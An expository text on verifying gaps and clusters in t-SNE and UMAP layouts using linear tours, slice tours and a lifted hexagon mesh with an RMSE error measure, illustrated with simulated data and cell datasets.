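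For example, let the red group consist of $r_1 = (1, 2, 0, 3)$ and $r_2 = (2, 1, 1, 0)$, and the blue group of $b_1 = (6, 2, 4, 1)$ and $b_2 = (7, 1, 0, 2)$. The distances between the groups are:

| Pair | View of variables 1 and 2 | View of variables 2 and 4 | Full space |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1, b_1$ | 5.00 | 2.00 | 6.71 |
| $r_1, b_2$ | 6.08 | 1.41 | 6.16 |
| $r_2, b_1$ | 4.12 | 1.41 | 5.20 |
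| $r_2, b_2$ | 5.00 | 2.00 | 5.48 |

The view of variables 1 and 2 has a gap of 4.12, and all the full-space distances are larger. In the view of variables 2 and 4, the line between the red dots crosses the line between the blue dots, so a viewer would see no gap.

t-SNE provides no such lower bound, because, as Bergam and colleagues proved, the same layout can come from groups with almost no separation. Linear views are also more stable. If noise moves a point by some distance, its dot moves by at most that distance. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all one unit apart and made slightly different versions of this dataset, with squared distances that differed by no more than about 1%. The t-SNE plots of these versions looked strikingly different.

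The lower bound is in the units of the displayed data. Lee, Laa and Cook (2020), in *Casting Multiple Shadows*, usually "sphere" their data before a tour, rescaling the principal components to equal variance. This stretches the weak components, so a gap of $g$ in the sphered data guarantees a distance of only $s_{\min}\,g$ in the original units, where $s_{\min}$ is the smallest standard deviation among the components they keep. If $s_{\min}$ is 0.2, a gap of 3 on the screen guarantees a distance of at least 0.6.

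In thousands of dimensions, showing that members of different groups are at least some distance apart is a weak result. Suppose that within each group, all 4,096 activations vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Two members of the same group are then typically about 90 units apart ($\sqrt{2 \times 4096}$), so a distance of at least 5 between members of different groups is unsurprising. But if a straight empty strip separates the groups on the screen, then an empty slab of the same width, with flat parallel sides, separates them in the full space. This is a much stronger result, because most ways of dividing a cloud of points in two leave no such slab, at least when there are many more points than dimensions.

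Groups separated by a wide slab can still be close together relative to their own spread. If the group means in this example are 10 units apart, a view that contains the line between them shows two compact clusters with a clear gap. But the typical full-space distance is 90.5 within a group and 91.1 between groups, which gives a silhouette score of about 0.006. The gap is real, but the view leaves out nearly all of the spread within each group. So a tour can also make groups look more separate than they are by full-space distance.

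### Why overlap proves much less

Two groups that overlap in every view so far may still separate in the next one, as the four points above illustrate. The chance that a random tour reaches such a view depends heavily on the number of dimensions. But if the two groups are chosen in advance, a researcher can directly calculate the view that best separates them.

The calculation uses the convex hull of each group, which is the set of all weighted averages of its points. Some linear view shows a straight gap between two groups exactly when their hulls don't touch, and the widest such gap equals the distance between the hulls. The standard method for finding it is the hard-margin support vector machine, a classifier that Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, describe as a search for the direction with the largest margin.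 With $y_i = 1$ for red points and $y_i = -1$ for blue ones, it solves

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w^{\mathsf T}x_i + b) \ge 1 \text{ for all } i,$$

and the gap along $w$ is $2/\lVert w\rVert$. For the four points above, it is 4.86. This is more than the 4.12 in the view of variables 1 and 2 and less than 5.20, the smallest full-space distance between the groups. If the problem has no solution, no linear view of these points has a straight gap between the two groups.

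Two groups can overlap in every linear view without touching. For example, if a solid ball of radius 1 sits at the centre of a hollow shell of radius 3, in three or more dimensions, every point of the ball is at least 2 units from the shell. Yet each linear view shows the ball as a disc of radius 1 and the shell as a filled disc of radius 3 around the same centre. The shell fills its disc because, at any distance $r \le 3$ from the centre of the screen, some point of the shell lies $\sqrt{9 - r^2}$ in front of or behind the screen. In ten dimensions, about 38% of the shell's points land on the disc of the ball.

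With enough points, UMAP would find no neighbours across the space between the ball and the shell and could correctly draw two clusters. A researcher who checked this plot with a tour would see the ball and the shell overlap in every view and might wrongly conclude that the gap between the clusters was false.

### Slice tours

Laa, Cook and Valencia (2019), in *A slice tour for finding hollowness in high-dimensional data*, developed a remedy for such cases. A slice tour goes through the same views as an ordinary tour but highlights only the points close to the plane of the view, which normally passes through the mean of the data. With the mean at the origin, the distance of point $x_i$ from the plane is

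$$h_i = \lVert x_i - (x_i^{\mathsf T}a_1)\,a_1 - (x_i^{\mathsf T}a_2)\,a_2 \rVert .$$

The program draws a point as a solid dot if $h_i$ is below a chosen thickness $h$, and as a faint speck otherwise. For the ball and shell with $h = 1$, the shell's solid dots are at least $\sqrt{9-1} = 2.83$ from the centre and the ball's are at most 1 from it, so a white ring appears between them. Laa and colleagues show the same effect for spheres and cubes in four dimensions, where slices easily distinguish solid shapes from hollow ones.

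They also tried the method on simulated pollen data, made for a 1986 statistics competition, in which the word "EUREKA" lies near the centre of a five-dimensional cloud. Ordinary projections generally hide the word behind the other points, but zooming in on a thin slice reveals it. In a wine dataset, slices showed that a classifier had drawn a spherical boundary around one class.

A slice can also show that points are close, which an ordinary projection can't. Two solid dots a distance $s$ apart on the screen are less than $\sqrt{s^2 + 4h^2}$ apart in the full space, so two that coincide on the screen are less than $2h$ apart. But a gap in a slice is evidence only about the points in that slice, and the groups on either side of it may join elsewhere.

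The choice of slice matters too. In *Hole or Grain?* (Laa, Cook and colleagues, 2020), one slice through a hollow four-dimensional dataset reveals the hole and another misses it. To find good slices, the guided tour in that paper divides the view into bins. For each bin $k$ it compares $s_k$, the share of the slice's points in that bin, with $c_k$, the corresponding share for points outside the slice. It then looks for the view with the largest value of

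$$I = \sum_k \,[\,c_k - s_k\,]_{>\varepsilon},$$

where the subscript means that differences of $\varepsilon$ or less, which chance could easily produce, count as zero. A large value points to a hole near the plane of the view, and swapping $c_k$ and $s_k$ turns the measure into a search for dense spots.

Slices become impractical as the number of dimensions grows. For points spread evenly through a ball of radius $R$, the share inside a central slice is

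$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{h}{R}\right)^{p-2}\left(p - (p-2)\frac{h^2}{R^2}\right).$$

With $h$ at a tenth of the radius, this fraction is 15% in three dimensions, 2% in four, 0.25% in five and about one point in 20 million in ten. The program compensates by making the slice thicker, with a default of $h = 0.1^{1/(p-2)}$ for data of radius 1. That is 0.46 in five dimensions but 0.9994 in 4,096, where the slice reaches almost to the edge of the data. Laa and colleagues intend the method for a fairly small $p$ and advise first reducing the number of dimensions when it is very high.

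### Checking gaps, splits and distances

To check a suspicious gap in a layout, a researcher can select one of the two clusters beside it and watch the same points in the tour, a technique called linked brushing. If any view in the tour shows a gap between the clusters, the gap in the layout is real in these data, though its width is still unreliable. If a long tour never shows one, the gap is probably false, but the tour can't prove this. The researcher can also calculate the smallest distance between the two clusters in the full space, since no view can show a wider gap than that. In high-dimensional data this limit is often too large to settle the question, because even nearest neighbours can be far apart.

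A suspected false split can be tested by checking whether the pieces stay together in the linear projections most likely to separate them, such as projections onto the line between their means. Lee, Laa and Cook simulated a branching tree with 3,000 noisy points in 100 dimensions, and t-SNE with default settings broke its main branch into three pieces. When they highlighted this branch in a tour of the first twelve principal components, it looked continuous and joined to all the others, which was correct because they had simulated it that way. With real data, the same tour would have been weaker evidence, because the twelve components held only about 70% of the variance and the tour would have missed a gap in the other 88 directions.

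In the same study, after the researchers changed the t-SNE settings, the tips of two branches appeared close together in the layout, but the tour showed them at opposite ends of the tree. A single view like this proves that the tips are far apart. So a tour can prove that a layout has put distant points together, but it can only show that a layout has probably pulled close points apart. Errors of this second kind include false gaps and false splits, which are the main reason for checking a layout.

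A single projection also cannot show which of two groups is nearer to a third, because it gives only a lower bound on each distance. It is better to calculate the distances in the full space, for instance between the group means or averaged over all pairs of points. Heulot, Fekete and Aupetit (2017), in *Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts*, tested a way of adding full-space distances to a plot. When the user points at a dot, the program colours the plot by full-space distance from that point, with the closest points in white. The eight test datasets had between 16 and 960 dimensions and known groups that did not overlap in the full space. Users tended to make errors where the plot was distorted if they had no colours to guide them. The colours helped with local questions, such as whether a point was an outlier.

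Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2026), in *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots*, measure the white space itself. They divide the layout into triangles with dots as corners and compare each triangle with the one that the same three points form in the full space. If a triangle takes up a share $u$ of the total area in the layout and $v$ in the full space, its distortion is

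$$D = \frac{u - v}{\max(u, v)}.$$

A triangle that takes up 4% of the layout's area but 1% of the full-space area scores 0.75, which marks a stretched region. The overall score, the Gap Index, averages the absolute values of $D$, giving large triangles more weight. In one test, Ros and colleagues took a plot of 5,000 points from a 200-dimensional ball and shifted the dots until gaps opened. Trustworthiness and continuity hardly changed, while the Gap Index rose from 0.444 to 0.745. But the method has trouble with many dimensions because, as they note, all full-space triangles can then have a similar area. When that happens, the score mostly reflects how densely the dots are packed in the layout.

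### Whether linear views are safe

A linear projection keeps straight lines straight and midpoints in the middle, but it shrinks some distances much more than others, depending on how much of each is perpendicular to the screen. Heulot and colleagues give the example of a flat projection of the globe in which Washington appears right next to Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar. Gamage, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Lying to Me*, consider linear projections safe because they "do not warp the space", but that does not rule out this kind of distortion.

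Ros and colleagues found a similar problem with a PCA plot of 1,000 points on five faces of a cube. Four faces collapsed into lines that formed a dense square outline, and the points of the fifth filled the inside. That face is a fifth of the surface in the data, but it took up almost the whole plot. The plot scored 0.755 on the Gap Index, which indicates severe distortion, although no distance in it was longer than in the data.

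A linear view can also hide separate groups just because they are small and close together. In their review of tours, Lee and colleagues discuss ten-dimensional data with six clusters, three of them tiny and very close together. t-SNE clearly separated all six. The tour correctly showed how small and close the three were, so a viewer could easily have missed them. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend using t-SNE to suggest groups and the tour to show their true sizes and distances.

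Gamage and colleagues qualify their claim by noting that linear views can be cluttered, large patterns can obscure small ones, and high-dimensional points tend to pile up near the centre. Linear projections are safe only in that they never create a gap between points that touch in the data.

### The sample and the population

A view can prove facts about a gap only for the activation vectors that the researcher recorded (the sample). Interpretability researchers usually want to know about all the vectors that the layer would produce for some broad range of inputs (the population). A gap in the sample may result from the choice of inputs. If half the prompts are about cooking and half are about tax law, there may be no points in between because nobody wrote a prompt that involves both, such as a question about the tax on restaurant meals.

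Having few points relative to the number of dimensions creates another problem. Carmichael and Marron discuss $n$ points in at least $n - 1$ dimensions. Unless the points line up in some special way, any division of them into two groups has a direction along which each group collapses to a single point. Suppose 400 vectors of pure noise, each with 4,096 numbers of standard deviation 1, are split into two halves at random. Some view shows the halves as two dots about 6 units apart. This gap is real in the sample, since the inequality has no exceptions, but it provides no information about the population. For the same reason, a sparse sample from a ball and a shell in thousands of dimensions would have a view with a clean gap, even though the complete shapes overlap in every view.

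No finite number of inputs can prove that a gap in the projection is completely empty for the whole population, although a single new input whose vector falls inside the gap proves that it isn't. The researcher can estimate how rare such inputs are by fixing the view and the edges of the gap before recording new activations.

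## Drawing the 2D plot inside the high-dimensional data

Gamage and colleagues combine the layout and the tour in one picture, so the viewer doesn't have to match two separate ones, as is normally the case. Their algorithm turns the layout into a wire mesh, places the mesh among the original points in all $p$ dimensions, and shows both in a tour. If the layout represents the data well, the mesh runs through the points everywhere. If not, parts of it lie far from the points, stretch across empty space or double back on themselves.

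Analysts draw a fitted line over a scatterplot to see how well it fits the data. Gamage and colleagues likewise treat a 2D layout as a fitted model, in which each position in the plot represents a point in the full space. With PCA, that point is easy to find because the plot is a plane through the data. t-SNE and UMAP provide only the positions of the dots, so Gamage and colleagues' algorithm has to reconstruct a surface from them.

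The newest version of the paper has a new title, *Choosing Better NLDR Layouts by Evaluating the Model in the High-Dimensional Data Space*. (NLDR, or nonlinear dimension reduction, is the family of methods that includes t-SNE and UMAP.) This version is a chapter in the doctoral thesis of Gamage, who also publishes as Jayani Lakshika. Lakshika (2026) reports there that the authors have revised the paper and resubmitted it to the *Journal of Computational and Graphical Statistics*. The algorithm is essentially unchanged, but the authors now call its error measure, the root mean squared error (RMSE), the "hexbin error". *quollr* (Gamage, Cook and colleagues, 2025) describes the same team's R package of that name, which carries out the whole procedure.

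### The 2NC7 data

The authors demonstrate the algorithm on an artificial dataset called 2NC7, which has two nonlinear clusters of 1,000 points each in seven dimensions. The appendix to *Choosing Better NLDR Layouts* gives the recipe. One cluster is a sheet bent into the shape of a C, with $\theta$ spread evenly between $-3\pi/2$ and 0, $X_2$ spread evenly between 0 and 2, and

$$X_1 = \sin\theta, \qquad X_3 = 1 - \cos\theta, \qquad X_4 = \cos\theta.$$

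Two numbers, $\theta$ and $X_2$, fix a point's position on this sheet, so its intrinsic dimension is two. In the other cluster, $X_3 = -(X_1^3 + X_2)$, while $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_4$ vary independently over ranges of 2, 3 and 2 units. That cluster therefore has an intrinsic dimension of three, and no 2D layout can show it without loss. The variables $X_5$, $X_6$ and $X_7$ contain only low-amplitude noise.

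The authors think an ideal layout would show two moderately separated clusters, flatten the curves and keep nearby points together. For data generated by this recipe, even a moderate separation overstates the gap. Both clusters can contain points very close to $(0, 0, 0, 1)$ in the first four variables, so a large enough sample would leave almost no gap between them.

### From the layout to a flat mesh

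The algorithm first rescales the layout to a width of one and keeps its proportions, so a layout whose height is $r$ times its width ends up $r$ units high. It then covers the layout with regular hexagons. The user chooses $b_1$, the number of hexagons across, and the program calculates the number of rows,

$$b_2 = \left\lceil 1 + \frac{2\,[\,r + q(1+r)\,]\,(b_1 - 1)}{\sqrt{3}\,(1+2q)} \right\rceil,$$

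where $q$ is a margin around the layout, 0.1 by default, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. A square layout needs more rows than columns because the rows interlock, which puts them only $\sqrt{3}/2$ of a hexagon's width apart.

Each dot then goes to the hexagon with the nearest centre. If several centres are equally near, it goes to the one with the lowest number. Gamage and colleagues tried three grids on a t-SNE layout of 2NC7 with a perplexity of 47:

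| Hexagons across × rows | All hexagons | Occupied hexagons | Points per occupied hexagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 18 | 270 | 98 | 20.4 |
| 24 × 29 | 696 | 209 | 9.6 |
| 35 × 42 | 1,470 | 386 | 5.2 |

The program joins the hexagon centres by Delaunay triangulation, which connects points into triangles so that no point lies inside the circle through any triangle's corners. On a full hexagonal grid, this links each centre to its six neighbours, except at the edges. The workflow in the package's tutorial, *Algorithm for visualising the model overlaid on high-dimensional data*, then keeps only the links between occupied hexagons, so a band of empty hexagons in the layout cuts the mesh into separate pieces.

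Gamage and colleagues prefer to group the dots into hexagons rather than triangulate the dots directly, because the resulting surface is more stable and less noisy. The user can remove hexagons that contain very few dots, which makes the surface tidier but may open holes in it or keep it from reaching sparse regions.

### Lifting the mesh into the full space

So far the mesh is flat. To lift it, the algorithm replaces the centre of each hexagon $h$ with the average of the original data points whose dots lie in that hexagon:

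$$C_h = \frac{1}{n_h} \sum_{i \in h} x_i,$$

where $n_h$ is the number of these points. The lifted centre $C_h$ has $p$ coordinates, like the points themselves. The links stay the same, so a straight line still connects the lifted centres of neighbouring hexagons, however far apart they now are.

The tour applies the same projection matrix to the data and the mesh. Because the projection is linear, each lifted centre appears in every frame at the average position of its own points, and the links between centres stay straight. A projection can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so one view is enough to show that the mesh fits badly somewhere, but not to show that it fits well.

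A mesh made of averages doesn't reach the outer edge of the data. In directions where the points in a hexagon differ only by random noise, an average of ten points varies about a third as much as the points themselves. A viewer will therefore often see the mesh running through the middle of a thicker cloud, which alone is not a reason to reject a layout.

For the t-SNE layout of 2NC7, the mesh follows the C-shaped sheet closely and the other cluster less closely. The layout also has small gaps inside both clusters, which leave holes in the mesh. The paper reports that these gaps appear whatever the settings and have little effect on the lifted mesh.

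### Residuals and RMSE

The residual of a data point is its full-space distance from the lifted centre of its hexagon, $e_i = \lVert x_i - C_h \rVert$. With $m$ occupied hexagons, the RMSE combines all the residuals into one number:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} \sum_{h=1}^{m} \sum_{i \in h} \lVert x_i - C_h \rVert^2}.$$

For example, if a layout puts the points $(0,0,0)$ and $(2,0,0)$ in one hexagon and $(4,0,0)$ and $(4,2,0)$ in another, the lifted centres are $(1,0,0)$ and $(4,1,0)$. Every point is 1 unit from its centre, so the RMSE is 1.

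Suppose a different layout puts the first point with the third and the second with the fourth. The lifted centres become $(2,0,0)$ and $(3,1,0)$. The first and third points are 2 units from their centre, and the second and fourth are $\sqrt{2}$ units from theirs. The squared residuals add up to $4 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 12$, and the RMSE is $\sqrt{12/4} = \sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. The error is higher, as it should be, because this layout puts together points that are farther apart in the data.

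A little algebra turns the formula into a sum over pairs of points in the same hexagon:

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{h=1}^{m} \frac{1}{n_h} \sum_{\substack{i<j \\ i,j \in h}} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2.$$

In the better grouping, each pair has a squared distance of 4, which gives $(4/2 + 4/2)/4 = 1$ as before. So the RMSE is low when points that share a hexagon are close together in the full space, and distances between points in different hexagons don't affect it. The clustering method k-means minimises the same quantity, so running it with $m$ groups would estimate the lowest RMSE that any layout with $m$ occupied hexagons could reach. That estimate would be a baseline for judging whether an error is large.

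In the t-SNE layout of 2NC7, most of the large residuals are in the cluster with three intrinsic dimensions. Gamage and colleagues attribute this to the extra dimension, which a flat layout can't represent. The cluster's size probably also contributes. Calculated from the published recipe, its total variance is about 7.3, against 1.7 for the C-shaped cluster, mainly because $X_1^3$ covers a wide range. t-SNE tends to draw tight and loose groups at similar sizes, so a hexagon in the larger cluster would cover a larger region of the full space, and its residuals would be higher even if the cluster were a perfect sheet.

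The package calculates the error slightly differently. As Gamage and colleagues describe it, the function `glance()` first assigns each point to the nearest lifted centre in the full space, and that centre may belong to a different hexagon from the one that contains the point's dot. In the worse grouping above, the second point coincides with the lifted centre of the other pair, so its residual drops from $\sqrt{2}$ to 0. The third point's residual drops from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$, and the RMSE falls from 1.73 to 1.41.

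This shortcut can hide the mistakes that the check is supposed to find. Suppose t-SNE puts a single dot in the middle of the wrong cluster. The formula in the paper gives that point a large residual, but `glance()` measures its distance to a centre in the right cluster and returns a small one. Calculating residuals from the hexagons that contain the dots is safer. An analyst can also list the points whose nearest lifted centres belong to hexagons far from their own dots in the layout.

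### Placing new points

Assigning points to the nearest lifted centre makes more sense for points that were not in the layout. To place a new point $x'$, the program finds the lifted centre closest to it in the full space and draws a dot at the centre of the corresponding hexagon in the 2D plot. This works for any layout method, including standard t-SNE, which, unlike UMAP, has no procedure of its own for new points.

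In the better grouping of the four points, a new point $(5,1,0)$ is assigned to the hexagon whose lifted centre is $(4,1,0)$, 1 unit away. The point $(4,1,50)$ would be assigned to the same hexagon, even though it is 50 units from the centre. The rule places every new point somewhere on the existing mesh, so an input unlike anything in the original data can appear in the middle of an existing cluster. The analyst has to check a point's distance from the lifted centre as well as its position in the plot.

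### Choosing the number of hexagons

*Choosing Better NLDR Layouts* sets $b_1 = n^{1/3}$ by default, in line with a known rule for the width of histogram bars. This gives about 13 hexagons across for the 2,000 points of 2NC7 and 17 for 5,000 activation vectors. The package's functions instead default to $b_1 = 30$, according to its manual, *Visualising How Nonlinear Dimension Reduction Warps Your Data* (Gamage, Cook and colleagues, 2025). The two defaults agree only at 27,000 points, so anyone who compares results should report the grid.

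The authors recommend trying from 2 up to $\sqrt{n/r}$ hexagons across, which gives roughly as many hexagons as data points at the upper limit. The RMSE alone isn't enough to choose the number, because it generally falls as the hexagons shrink and reaches zero once every point has its own hexagon, however bad the layout. The authors suggest looking for the width just before the RMSE rises sharply, but on 2NC7 it rose steadily, so there was no clear choice. With 35 hexagons across, the mesh broke up even where the data are continuous, which they took as a sign of too many hexagons.

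To compare several layouts, they therefore plot each layout's RMSE over a range of hexagon widths and look for a layout whose error is low throughout. They then inspect the best candidates in a tour. *menuraR*, a web application built on quollr, lets users make this comparison without programming.

### How different errors look

In a false split, two pieces of mesh meet or nearly meet in the full space, but a band of empty hexagons separates them in the layout. The tour shows their cut edges running alongside each other. The RMSE does not detect the split, because a cut between hexagons does not change what each hexagon contains.

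Overlap on the screen doesn't prove closeness, so it is better to check with a calculation. For each lifted centre along the torn edge of one piece, the analyst finds the nearest lifted centre in the other piece. If these distances are about as long as the ordinary links inside each piece, the split is probably false. If the pieces are distinct groups that the layout has drawn too far apart, the distances are longer than ordinary links but much shorter than the white space suggests.

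The opposite mistake, placing distant points side by side in the 2D plot, produces long links. The lifted centres of neighbouring hexagons are then far apart, and the lines between them cross regions with few or no points. In their package paper, Gamage and colleagues take such lines in a plot of mouse cells as a sign that one of the published clusters should probably be two. If distant points share a single hexagon, its lifted centre lies somewhere between them, possibly in empty space. This is the clearest case of a poor fit, because the mesh is far from the data and points on all sides have large residuals.

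A mesh can also stay near the data but twist. On 2NC7, Gamage and colleagues found extreme twisting in a layout by PHATE, a method that models how a random walk would spread through the data. The PHATE mesh turned back and forth across both clusters and covered less of their width than the t-SNE mesh did. Every method they tried produced some twisting. Twisting means that points close together in the full space have ended up in different parts of the layout, even though each hexagon by itself may contain similar points.

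### Linked brushing

When part of a mesh looks wrong, the viewer can find the matching part of the layout with linked brushing, where dragging a rectangle over points in one plot highlights the same points in the other.

Lee and colleagues built their R package, liminal, around this technique. It shows a layout and a tour side by side, without a mesh. The viewer can check for two kinds of error by brushing points in one plot and looking at them in the other. To find points that are close in the layout but far apart in the data, the viewer brushes a small patch of the layout and watches whether the highlighted points scatter in the tour. To find points that are close in the data but far apart in the layout, the viewer brushes a clump in the tour and checks where its points lie in the layout.

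A single frame can be proof only in the first check. In the second, the viewer should let the tour continue and drop the points that drift away from the clump.

In *Explore non-linear embeddings with liminal*, Lee uses brushing to trace a false split in the main branch of a simulated tree, much like the one Lee, Laa and Cook found. Colour labels made this easier because Lee knew in advance which points belonged to the branch. A researcher with unlabelled activations would first have to suspect that two clusters belong together.

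quollr adds the mesh to the tour and can link a third plot that shows the distribution of the residuals. A viewer can select the largest residuals and see at once where they lie in the layout and in the data. In the package's own demonstration, on points from an S-shaped surface, the large residuals marked a sparse bridge in the UMAP layout. Brushing also pauses the tour, so the viewer can study the current frame. One link is missing so far: if the points have cluster colours, choosing a cluster through the tour's menu doesn't highlight it in the layout.

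### What the RMSE says about gaps

Gamage and colleagues used the RMSE to compare six layouts of 2NC7, two by t-SNE and one each by UMAP, PHATE and two related methods, TriMap and PaCMAP. They chose the t-SNE layout with a perplexity of 47. A layout with a poor RMSE at all hexagon widths did best on three other quality scores, including the rank correlation between distances in the layout and distances in the full space.

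The paper's explanation for the disagreement is convincing. With two clusters, distances in the full space are short within clusters and long between them. Any layout that moves the clusters far apart reproduces this division, which raises its correlation even if the gap is much too wide. Exaggerated gaps therefore raise all three scores.

The RMSE has a different problem: it doesn't measure whether the gap between two clusters has the right width, because its formula depends only on which points share a hexagon. Moving two clusters further apart in a finished layout, while keeping the same points in every hexagon, doesn't change the lifted centres, the residuals or the RMSE. The same is true of the nearest-centre version in `glance()`.

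In practice the contents of the hexagons do change, because the program rescales every layout to a width of one. At a fixed hexagon width, a wider gap leaves fewer hexagons for the clusters. Suppose a layout has two square clusters, each 1 unit wide, and the grid is 24 hexagons across. If the gap between the clusters is 0.2 units, the layout is 2.2 units wide and the clusters fill about 175 hexagons. If the gap is 2 units, the layout is 4 units wide and they fill only about 53. Each hexagon then covers 1.8 times as wide a region of the cluster. If the clusters are smooth sheets in the full space, the RMSE rises by about the same factor.

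This increase would be just as large if the clusters really were far apart in the data. A single remote dot can have the same effect, since it also stretches the layout and leaves less of the grid for everything else. At a fixed width, then, the RMSE tends to be higher for layouts with wide gaps, whether or not the gaps are correct. When a layout with wide gaps has a higher RMSE than one with narrow gaps, some of the difference may come from the grid.

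### Comparing layouts at equal numbers of occupied hexagons

A fairer comparison would set the hexagon width separately for each layout, so that every layout has the same number of occupied hexagons. In the example, the layout with the wide gap would need smaller hexagons to occupy 175. Each hexagon would then cover about the same part of a cluster in both layouts, and the RMSE values would be nearly equal, as they should be for layouts that differ only in the gap.

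This can reverse the ranking of the two layouts. Suppose the layout with the wide gap arranges the points inside its clusters better, so that its RMSE is 20% lower when both layouts fill equally many hexagons. At a fixed width, the squeezing caused by the gap multiplies its RMSE by 1.8, which makes it about 45% higher than the other layout's.

*Choosing Better NLDR Layouts* includes such a comparison, which was not in the paper's first version. It plots the RMSE against the average number of points per occupied hexagon, $n/m$. All the layouts show the same $n$ points, so an equal average means an equal number of occupied hexagons. The differences between the 2NC7 layouts are smaller in this plot than at fixed widths, and the same is true for the cell and digit data. The authors conclude that some of the original differences came from how densely the layouts pack their points, but they keep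 their preferred layouts. However, the smaller differences make the order of close competitors less certain. The package's function `find_non_empty_bins()` already finds a grid with a chosen number of occupied hexagons, so an analyst can easily check whether a ranking holds at several values of $m$.

Equal numbers remove an unfair penalty, but the RMSE still doesn't measure the gaps between clusters. Two layouts with the same clusters now get about the same score even if the gaps are very different or whole clusters are in different parts of the page. Wider hexagons help to some extent because they combine larger regions, and the authors use them to judge the broad structure of a layout. But as long as no hexagon contains points from two clusters, the distance between those clusters doesn't affect the score. To judge a gap, the analyst has to look at the two pieces of mesh in the tour or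 measure the distance between them in the full space.

### The limits of straight-line distance

The paper cautions that the Euclidean distance used in the RMSE "can be sub-optimal" for nonlinear fits. The newer version suggests geodesic distance, which follows the shape of the data, as an alternative.

The two ends of the C-shaped cluster in 2NC7 are about 1.7 units apart in a straight line when $X_2$ is the same, but about 5.7 units apart along the sheet. If a layout put one point from each end into the same hexagon, the lifted centre would lie in the empty space between the ends, and each point would have a residual of only about 0.87. This would count as a moderate error in the RMSE, even though the layout had joined opposite ends of the sheet.

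Geodesic distances would raise the penalty, but on real data nobody knows the true surface, so programs usually estimate them by adding up short steps between nearest neighbours. A few false links across the opening of the C would make its ends look close again. Since t-SNE and UMAP also rely on nearest neighbours, the same false links could distort both the layout and the measure meant to check it. Euclidean distance is cruder on a curved sheet, but it doesn't depend on a neighbour graph.

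## Evidence that the check exposes misleading plots

Most tests of the check are worked examples in which a tool's developers compare a layout with a tour and report what they see. The results are easiest to judge with simulated data, because the number and positions of the groups are known in advance.

### Simulated data

Lee and colleagues started with five round clusters in ten dimensions, which t-SNE should handle well. With default settings, t-SNE drew five separate clusters in the shape of a star. A grand tour of all ten dimensions also showed five clusters, though more crowded than in the layout. The check was therefore right not to flag the layout as misleading, which matters because a check that flagged every layout would be useless.

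Their next dataset, like the one in their review of tours, has six groups in ten dimensions, three of them small and close together. The t-SNE layout showed all six, but brushing revealed that it placed the three small ones much too far apart. In the tour, the small groups became visible only after zooming in and highlighting, so a viewer using only the tour might have counted four groups.

The hardest of these simulations was the branching tree, where the tour showed that the layout had falsely split the main branch. A PCA plot would probably not have shown this, because the first two components hide that branch behind the others. The tour also showed a lot of noise along the branches that wasn't visible in the layout. Lee and colleagues then tried to fix the layout by starting t-SNE from the PCA plot instead of at random and raising the perplexity from 30 to 100. The new layout grouped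 the points at the ends of the tree into three clusters, but it also wrongly put two distant branch tips side by side.

Gamage and colleagues simulated five Gaussian clusters in four dimensions and made layouts with t-SNE, UMAP and PaCMAP, all with default settings. Each layout shows five clusters, and the layouts look different only in the gaps between them. The researchers then drew each layout's mesh inside the four-dimensional data. A four-dimensional ball can't be flattened into two dimensions without distortion, so they expected each mesh to fold through its cluster like a crumpled sheet of paper. The t-SNE and UMAP meshes mostly did this, but PaCMAP's mesh was flat in every cluster. They don't know why. Different clusters look flat in different views, which suggests that PaCMAP didn't order the points along the principal components of the whole dataset, since that should make the flat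 pieces parallel.

Gamage and colleagues call the PaCMAP layout inadequate for this reason, but whether it is adequate depends on its use. When the mesh is flat, a dot's place within its cluster depends on two directions of the ball and provides almost no information about the other two. If the standard deviation is 1 in every direction and each hexagon holds many points, the two missing directions alone bring the RMSE to about $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. This doesn't affect a reader who only wants to count clusters, but one who compares dots within a cluster could mistake points on opposite sides of the ball for neighbours.

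They also simulated a curved two-dimensional sheet in four dimensions, with many points at one end and few at the other. The sheet would be a rectangle if flattened, but t-SNE produced a triangle. When they brushed the top of the triangle, the tour highlighted the whole sparse end of the sheet, where the points had large residuals. Brushing another corner highlighted only one corner of the dense end, where the residuals were small. t-SNE had contracted an edge of the sheet into a corner of the triangle. This fits the way t-SNE rescales distances around each point, which gives sparse regions little space in the plot. Gamage and colleagues report the same effect with the other methods, so dots that are close together in a layout may come from a sparse region of the full space.

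### Cells and handwritten digits

With real data, there is usually no known right answer, and the layout and the tour may be based on different inputs. Lee and colleagues reduced published gene-activity measurements of mouse retina cells to 25 principal components. They clustered the cells and made a t-SNE layout from all 25 components. The tour covered only 4,590 cells, about a tenth of the total, and only the first five components, which hold about 20% of the variance.

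The clusters were arranged in much the same way in both views, with a few exceptions. Cluster 9 lay far from the others in the tour, but t-SNE placed some of its cells in cluster 3. This is the most secure finding, because a projection can't make distances longer. Clusters 2, 4, 6 and 11 formed one clump in the tour, while t-SNE spread them out. This difference isn't evidence against t-SNE, because t-SNE used 20 components that the tour left out, and the four clusters may differ along them. Lee and colleagues omitted these components because each holds less than 1% of the variance, but together they could hold almost as much as the first five.

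Lee and colleagues attribute the clump to crowding in the tour, and do not blame t-SNE for it either. They then ran a tour of ten genes that are especially active in cluster 2. All four clusters moved away from the rest, but they lay along a common path, with the genes about equally active in each. The genes had been chosen by testing for differences between these same clusters, so some separation was to be expected. The more informative result is that cluster 2 did not stand out from its three neighbours.

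In their main biological example, Gamage and colleagues avoided the mismatch by using the same nine principal components for the layouts and the tour. The data are 1,000 gene measurements on each of 2,622 human blood cells. A UMAP layout that another team published in 2024 shows three clusters with wide gaps between them. Gamage and colleagues compared it with seven other layouts of the same cells. Some of the eight layouts show three to six well-separated clusters, one shows stringy branches, and others show clusters that barely separate.

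The published layout had a higher RMSE than three of the other layouts. Gamage and colleagues preferred a t-SNE layout with three or perhaps four clusters and narrow gaps. In the tour, three clusters seemed reasonable, but the gaps between them were small.

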